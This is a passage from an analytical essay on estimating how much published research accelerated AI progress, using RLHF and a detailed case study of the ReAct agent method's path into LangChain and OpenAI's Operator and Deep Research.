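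One piece of his evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Irving said that his DeepMind colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". DeepMind apparently had the idea already, so GPT-3 may have mattered mostly because it led the company to put more resources into scaling. Someone looking for who had the idea first would miss that effect.

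### Projects that never became products

Abandoned projects can show that a lab had an idea and what stopped the lab from using it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) gives an example from OpenAI. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they would rate highly. In mid-2017 he tried it on language models with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

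Suppose a company secretly tried an idea and dropped it, and a university then published a working version. The company might have tried again anyway once it had a better model, in which case the paper saved little time. Or its managers might have given up on the idea, and the paper might have changed their minds years before anything else would have. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know about the failed attempt, why the company stopped, and whether it planned to try again.

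Even the people who develop a method can misjudge when it will become practical. Christiano expected some follow-up methods, including one in which models debate each other, to become workable with a fairly small version of GPT-3. He says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. An outsider guessing B for someone else's project would probably do no better.

### Indirect routes

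Engineers often benefit from research they haven't read. NVIDIA based its Megatron language model heavily on OpenAI's GPT-2 and published the training code in 2019. Cottier found that several models comparable to GPT-3, including Meta's OPT-175B, used later versions of this code. Their engineers benefited indirectly from the GPT-2 research, whether or not they had read the paper.

Users of such a framework may not know how much time it saved them either. One student who had reproduced GPT-2 said that a high school student could do it with the Megatron code and enough money. But Sid Black, who worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that he was glad to have Megatron and a similar tool, although they were frustrating and slow to work with.

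A benchmark can influence a product without supplying a method. For example, SWE-bench helped lead Anthropic's engineers to require that a tool receive full file paths, but they found that fix themselves. Training data can also carry influence, as with the Kimi model that its developers trained inside rival harnesses.

These routes make it unreliable to measure acceleration by comparing companies that read a paper with companies that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the readers release a feature after 8 months and the others, who learned the idea from a framework based on the paper, release it after 10. From this comparison, the paper appears to have saved two months. But if both groups would have taken 20 months without the paper and the framework, the paper saved the readers 12 months and the others 10.

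### Why shares of credit have no unique answer

People sometimes want to know what percentage of an advance a paper was responsible for. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, starts from the usual definition of counterfactual impact:

impact of one contributor = value with everyone − value without that contributor

Suppose two papers, one on calling tools and one on recovering from errors, together made a product arrive 12 months early, and neither would have saved any time without the other. Removing either paper would lose all 12 months, so each has an impact of 12 months. The two impacts add up to 24 months, twice the time actually saved.

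If the papers are instead substitutes, meaning either one would have been enough, removing just one causes no delay. Each then has an impact of zero, although removing both would delay the capability by 12 months.

Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. It adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one adds. If two papers are both necessary, whichever is added second contributes the full 12 months, so each gets 6. Two papers that are substitutes also get 6 each, because whichever is added first contributes all 12.

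These shares always add up to the total, but they depend on who counts as a contributor. If we add the stronger model that the product also needed, each of the three necessary contributors gets 4 months. The tool-calling paper's share falls from 6 months to 4, although the history is the same. Splitting the model into its data, chips and training method would lower the paper's share again.

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a prize, but it doesn't measure acceleration. Without the tool-calling paper, the product would have arrived 12 months later, but we can't add that figure to the figures for other papers.

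### Christiano's estimate for RLHF

Christiano gave an unusually explicit estimate of how much a line of research sped up AI. In a footnote, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and that this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three or four years is about three or four days.

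He mainly argues that OpenAI had good substitutes. Developers could have trained a model to imitate good conversations, which he thinks works nearly as well, and someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He says John Schulman's team, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. In the model above, he is arguing that r was high by the time the other inputs were ready.

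The most detailed reply came from a commenter who thought RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which were released about two and a half years apart (the commenter wrote one and a half). The commenter said that in that time, Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined, was the only other lab focused on capabilities to set up its own RLHF system. DeepMind trained GopherCite on human preferences in 2022, but by then Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models, was working there.

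This is good evidence that independent discovery of RLHF was slower than Christiano's argument suggests. But OpenAI had been publishing on the method since 2017, and most labs apparently didn't pursue it. The publications therefore may not have sped those labs up much before ChatGPT, even if the research itself was very valuable to OpenAI. As with WebGPT, OpenAI didn't need to publish the work to use it.

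The two also disagreed about how good the substitutes were. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, to imitate outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and trained the next, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest improvements in the later version. These comparisons can't settle the disagreement, because the training data may also have differed. Even if the data were the same, both versions relied on human ratings, so the comparisons would isolate only the effect of the reinforcement learning step.

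The commenter later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved Bing chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another forum member's guess, and others thought Microsoft had simply trained the model poorly.

Both sides put numbers on the release of ChatGPT, which is a different event from the RLHF research.

| Event to remove from history | Who made the estimate | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
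|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | The commenter | 8 to 16 weeks |

The commenter thought ChatGPT had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. On those assumptions, RLHF would account for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable but was willing to accept it after the commenter explained that total investment might be $200 billion to $500 billion. Another participant thought the big technology companies were investing far less than that. None of these figures was measured, and a small change in the assumptions could easily double the number of weeks.

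Christiano also objected that if every event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total change in investment. Another reader replied that if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for all of it. Credit counted this way can add up to more than the total, so Christiano's objection doesn't rule out a large effect.

Nielsen (2023) objects more strongly in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He calls practical work on making models behave "extremely accelerationist" and thinks Christiano only partly faces up to the effects of his own research. Nielsen argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily provoke into saying terrible things, AI would still be a minor news story. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) also argues that much alignment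 work speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities.

Nielsen's comparison with Tay shows the value of having some way to control a chatbot, while Christiano compares RLHF with the next best way to do it. Both could be right, because a product may badly need some method of control without needing any particular one. Christiano's comparison is the relevant one for judging how much RLHF accelerated progress, although he may overrate the alternatives.

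Another commenter argued that if people would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect most science has. He is right, so showing that RLHF was inevitable doesn't show that his work sped it up only slightly. He argues convincingly that someone would have developed RLHF or a good substitute, but his case about when they would have done so is weaker.

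Christiano knew which experiments OpenAI had run, who was working on them and what they planned next, but he still had to guess. An outsider with a citation and two dates has much less information.

### Which records would narrow the range?

Dated experiment logs would help most with r. They would show whether a lab had tried an idea before the paper appeared, how far it got and why it stopped. They would also show when the other inputs were ready, which outsiders usually have to infer from model releases.

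Logs from many ideas could even give a rough estimate of the rate:

r ≈ ideas the lab found by itself ÷ total years it spent without knowing them

Suppose a lab overlooked ten published ideas when they came out. It later found six by itself and learned the other four from papers, and the periods before it knew each idea add up to 12 years. Its estimated rate of independent discovery is 6 / 12, or 0.5 per year. But with only six discoveries, any rate from about 0.2 to 1 is plausible. In the model above, that range corresponds to an expected acceleration of four months to four years. The estimate also applies only if the ten ideas were about as hard to find as the one in question.

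Records of what the engineers read and decided would show when they learned of a paper and what they changed afterwards. The most useful record would be a planning document in which the team schedules a feature earlier because of the paper and lists the alternatives it was considering, since one of those might have worked almost as well.

Surveys would be more useful before a release than after it. Mansfield surveyed executives when they already knew which products had succeeded. Cottier had a similar problem in reconstructing when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. One method based on trends in computing power put the expected date 25 months after the actual publication, and another put it 2 months after. A researcher's offhand remark suggested about 12. Cottier's combined estimate of 11 months depends heavily on how much weight he gave each method.

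A company could instead ask its engineers every few months when they expect to have certain capabilities and which obstacles are in the way, then ask again when an important paper appears. Any change in the forecast would be an estimate of how much the paper sped up the work, made before anyone knew the outcome. The engineers could be wrong, but researchers could check how accurate their earlier forecasts were. Researchers would also have to ask whether the engineers had already expected somebody to publish the idea, because then the first forecast would include some of the paper's benefit.

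Independent evaluators would need access to all these records under a confidentiality agreement. They should choose which features to study and include abandoned projects, because a company could otherwise pick the features that made its own staff look most inventive. They could publish a range for how much sooner each feature arrived without revealing how it works. With access to the company's computing power, they could also test the alternatives its engineers had considered and find out whether any would have been good enough to ship.

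## How far does the evidence go in one well-documented case, the ReAct method?

ReAct has left a fuller public record than most published agent methods. Its first author, Shunyu Yao, has explained how he came up with it and later worked on two of OpenAI's agents. LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, names the paper in its documentation. If outsiders can trace any published idea into a closed agent product, they should be able to trace this one.

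### How the method works

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model write its reasoning between actions. The model writes a thought, then requests an action, such as a search. Software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text the model reads before its next thought. The table shows an invented run for the question "Did the architect of the Sydney Opera House live to be 90?"

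| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need the architect's name, then his dates. | Search for "Sydney Opera House" | The Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the building. |
| Now I need Utzon's dates of birth and death. | Search for "Jørn Utzon" | Utzon was born on 9 April 1918 and died on 29 November 2008. |
| He turned 90 in April 2008, seven months before he died. | Answer "yes" | None |

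An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions, A. With ReAct it chooses from A ∪ L, where L is everything it could write in words. A thought comes from L, so it changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only adds to the context, c, that the model reads next:

next context = (c, thought)

In his 2024 interview with Latent Space, Yao put it more simply: thinking can be "an extra tool".

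For their main tests, Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B one to six worked examples written by people and let it continue in the same style, without training the model further.

### What the paper's tests found

The researchers tested ReAct on four benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, such as finding a desk lamp and examining a sheet of paper under it. In WebShop, the agent has to use a simulated online shop to buy a product that matches a customer's description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks.

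| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than both reasoning alone and asking the model directly for the answer, which scored 28.7%. The researchers read 200 runs to find out why. When the model only reasoned, 56% of its failures involved made-up facts or reasoning. ReAct had no failures of that kind in the sample, but 47% of its failures were other reasoning errors, such as repeating the same thought and action, and 23% followed searches that found nothing useful. The best score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking the most common of 21 answers that the model reached by reasoning alone.

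Adding thoughts to actions helped much more on ALFWorld, where it raised the score by 26 points. But both ALFWorld scores in the table are for the best of six prompts. Across all six, ReAct averaged 57% and ranged from 48% to 71%, though the prompts differed only in which two of three worked examples they included and in what order.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that ReAct did well on tasks like ALFWorld because the worked examples closely resembled the test tasks, not because the model alternated between reasoning and acting. It also finds that small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could hurt performance. The resemblance can't easily explain the whole 26-point gain, because Yao and colleagues made the actions-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same examples. Still, the criticism is a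 good reason not to expect a similar gain in a product, whose users ask for things that no example covers.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to how companies build agents now. When the researchers prompted smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct scored worst on HotpotQA of the four methods they compared. After they trained those models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct scored best.

### The record in order

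| Date | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| About November 2021 | Yao tries a prototype | His memory, almost three years later |
| 6 October 2022 | The preprint appears | Public listing |
| By 17 March 2023 | LangChain offers a ReAct loop | Blog post from that day |
| 13 June 2023 | OpenAI announces function calling | Launch post |
| June 2024 | Yao joins OpenAI | Published profile; his homepage named OpenAI by August |
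| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator | Launch post, which lists Yao |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI releases Deep Research | Launch post, which lists Yao |

The date of the prototype is the least certain. Yao places his first attempt before his Google internship and before chain-of-thought prompting. He told Latent Space that the idea came from thinking about how people play text adventure games. A player who meets a monster works out that they need the sword and must go through a door to get it, while the programs of the time tried millions of moves. Yao wondered why a program couldn't think too.

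The paper says Yao did the work during the internship, and *ReAct*, a Google blog post from that November (Yao and Cao, 2022), lists him as a student researcher. Neither source confirms the earlier prototype. If Yao's memory is right, he had the idea about a month before OpenAI posted its WebGPT paper. It also came from an everyday observation about how people play games, so someone at an AI company could plausibly have had it too.

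### From the paper to LangChain

LangChain took the method from the ReAct paper. The reference page for its *react* module says that the code "Implements the ReAct paper" and links to the preprint. Harrison Chase, LangChain's creator, was a guest host on the Latent Space interview. A regular host recalled Chase naming ReAct among the first papers he saw when he was getting inspired to build the framework. Chase said that people were already trying to get language models to call outside software, and that the paper offered a simple, general way to do it more reliably.

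LangChain doesn't date the module on that page. But on 17 March 2023, Willison linked to an essay about LangChain and ReAct, and later that day he wrote his own short Python version of the method (Willison, 2023, *March 2023*). OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins six days later. By then, OpenAI's engineers could have learned about ReAct from the paper, LangChain's code or a blog, though nothing public shows whether they did.

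In the original ReAct method, a model writes its action as ordinary text, and the surrounding software has to find the command in it, so unexpected wording can break the program. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI announced models trained to return a structured request instead, formatted to match a function the developer has described. It called this a way to "more reliably connect" its models to tools.

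ReAct may therefore have influenced function calling through OpenAI's customers. Developers who built agents with LangChain would have wanted more reliable tool calls, and OpenAI mentions in its announcement the "incredible applications" that developers had built on its models. But it doesn't name ReAct or LangChain there, and the earlier tool system it names is its own plugins. Developers who had never used ReAct would also have wanted reliable tool calls.

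### Which part of ReAct did products inherit?

On the day function calling was announced, Willison (2023) described it in *13th June 2023* as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Yao told Latent Space the following year that default function calling has "no inner monologue", meaning that the model doesn't write down its reasoning before it calls a tool. Willison was referring to the loop in ReAct, and Yao to the written thoughts.

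Chase distinguished three things people call ReAct: the specific way of prompting, the idea of thinking before acting, and the more general idea of taking actions in a loop. He said developers probably no longer use the specific prompting strategy heavily, since models now have tool calling. LangChain's current documentation is consistent with this, because it places the ReAct module in a package named langchain-classic.

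When Chase asked whether the concept was still in use, Yao said it was "more implicitly used than explicitly used". He credited the paper with two contributions. One was a single method for using tools in many environments, which he said later became "a trivial idea". The other was pairing reasoning with tool use, which he thought still mattered, especially when a tool is unlike anything in the model's training.

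Yao's modest answer is fairly credible because he could easily have claimed more for his best-known paper. However, he was describing how developers in general build agents. He had been at OpenAI for only a few months and didn't say whether its own agents used ReAct.

OpenAI described those agents four months later. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that the model behind Operator looks at a screenshot, reasons about its next step, and clicks, scrolls or types, repeating this until it finishes or needs the user. OpenAI says that this "inner monologue improves task performance". *Introducing deep research* (2025) includes sample runs in which short notes about the model's reasoning alternate with searches and visits to web pages.

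Operator and Deep Research therefore have the loop and the reasoning step, but show no sign of the original prompt. OpenAI trained the models behind both products with reinforcement learning, so they don't need worked examples of when to think. DAIR.AI says on its course page about *ReAct* that models now alternate between reasoning and acting "natively" and that a modern harness should stop imposing it. A developer who followed that advice would remove the last visible traces of ReAct from the harness, but the model would still alternate between the two.

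### Where else could OpenAI have got the idea?

OpenAI's WebGPT already acted in a loop in 2021, so OpenAI didn't need ReAct to learn that a model could do this. ReAct added written reasoning. Yao and colleagues say that the actions-only version of ReAct loosely resembles WebGPT, and that WebGPT didn't explicitly model thinking.

WebGPT's researchers also had prominent roles on Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists Reiichiro Nakano, WebGPT's first author, as one of two leads for the overall research. Three of his WebGPT co-authors, Kevin Button, Christina Kim and Long Ouyang, are among the other contributors. Yao (the ReAct author, since the physicist of the same name was at Anthropic at the time) is in the core team but not among the six "foundational research contributors". Yao is also a core contributor to Deep Research, while Jason Wei, the chain-of-thought paper's first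 author, is a foundational one.

Yao can't have brought ReAct to function calling, which OpenAI released a year before he joined. Operator was probably already under way when he arrived, since Reuters reported on OpenAI's plan for a "computer-using agent" in July 2024, about a month after he started. Isa Fulford's account suggests that the work leading to Deep Research also began before he joined. Yao may still have contributed a great deal to both products, but the credits don't specify his work.

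Yao's award profile on the Innovators Under 35 website calls ReAct "the most widely adopted method for building language agents" but gives no adoption figures. The profile also describes his work on Operator and Deep Research. It doesn't say that either product uses ReAct, though readers could get that impression.

The reasoning step has other possible origins too. *Inner Monologue*, a 2022 robotics paper by Huang and colleagues, appeared about three months before ReAct. It describes a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions and receives written feedback about the results. Yao and colleagues say that ReAct builds on this work, but argue that its "monologue" was limited to what the robot could observe and what it still had to do. When they restricted ReAct's thoughts in a similar way, its best ALFWorld score fell from 71% to 53%, and its average fell from 57% to 48%. The freer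 thoughts therefore helped, but they raised the average score by only about half as much as the best score.

OpenAI's use of the phrase "inner monologue" is weak evidence of a particular source. Yao uses the phrase, and it is the title of the robot paper, but it is also an ordinary English expression for thinking in words.

OpenAI's own reasoning models are a stronger rival explanation. The company says it trained Deep Research with "the same reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI o1". A model that has learned to reason before it answers will probably also reason before it calls a tool. OpenAI could have ended up with alternating reasoning and actions by giving a model like o1 a browser, even if nobody was trying to reproduce ReAct. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the probability of seeing this alternation were 90% when the team took the idea from ReAct and 80% when it extended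 o1, seeing it in the sample runs would raise a 50% belief in ReAct as the source to only about 53%.

The general idea of giving models tools has even more possible sources. *Foundations (2022–2023)*, an unsigned survey page, calls MRKL, a 2022 design that sends parts of a task to calculators and databases, a "direct ancestor" of today's tool-calling agents. The page also says that Toolformer prefigured function calling. Such claims are mostly judgements about resemblance. Labs also had their own plans. In its 2021 roadmap, Anthropic was reportedly considering how to train models to use tools.

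### What the evidence supports

The table lists what each kind of evidence shows about one part of ReAct, written reasoning between actions, in Operator and Deep Research. The percentages in the last row are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Use | Source | Gain | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch posts | Strong | Weak; OpenAI credits o1's methods for Deep Research and doesn't name ReAct | Weak; OpenAI claims a benefit but gives no figure | None |
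| Publication and release dates | None | Weak; the paper came out in time | None | Very weak |
| Yao's move to OpenAI and his credits | Weak | Moderate; he knew the method and worked on both products | None | Weak; both projects probably began before he joined |
| Interview with Yao and Chase | Moderate; they describe common practice | Strong for LangChain, weak for OpenAI | Weak | None |
| Public code | None; the behavior is in the models | Strong for LangChain, very weak for OpenAI | None | None |
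| Published experiments | None | None | Moderate; the models are old and the explanation is in dispute | None |
| Overall confidence | 98% that both products use it | 60% that ReAct was a source for at least one | 85% that removing it would make them worse | 20% that the paper brought either forward by more than three months |

The 60% estimate for ReAct as the source is well above what the launch posts alone would justify, because OpenAI's staff almost certainly knew the paper, its first author worked on both teams, and the idea could also have reached them indirectly. The estimate isn't higher because o1 is a very plausible alternative source.

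It is easier to judge whether reasoning helps an agent than how much it helps. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, more reasoning effort helped a lot in one harness but made little difference in the other. Reasoning clearly can help a current agent, but how much depends heavily on the rest of the system. Neither comparison shows how much worse Operator or Deep Research would perform without it.

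The estimate for acceleration is low mainly because OpenAI had so long to find the idea by itself. Operator came out two years and three months after the preprint. If the other parts of Operator were ready only at its release and the reasoning step took half a year to build, the formula from the previous section gives an expected acceleration of about ten months if OpenAI would have found the idea at a rate of 0.5 per year, but only five days at a rate of 2 per year. The number of similar projects in 2022 suggests that the rate was fairly high, though we can't tell from them what OpenAI's own researchers would have done.

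ReAct's more general contribution, a single method for using many tools, probably had a shorter head start, since Toolformer appeared four months later. If Toolformer would have appeared on the same date without ReAct, and would have served a developer equally well, then ReAct saved that developer at most four months on this part. This limit doesn't apply to the reasoning step, because Toolformer didn't have ReAct's written thoughts.

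To estimate the acceleration properly, outsiders would need to know whether anyone at OpenAI had tried making a model reason between actions before October 2022 and, if so, why they stopped. They would also need to know when the teams behind function calling, o1 and Operator first came across ReAct, and whether it changed their plans. For Operator and Deep Research, they would need to know when the vision, reinforcement learning and computing power became good enough for release. They would also need to know what the teams would have built instead, and whether OpenAI would have been willing to ship it.
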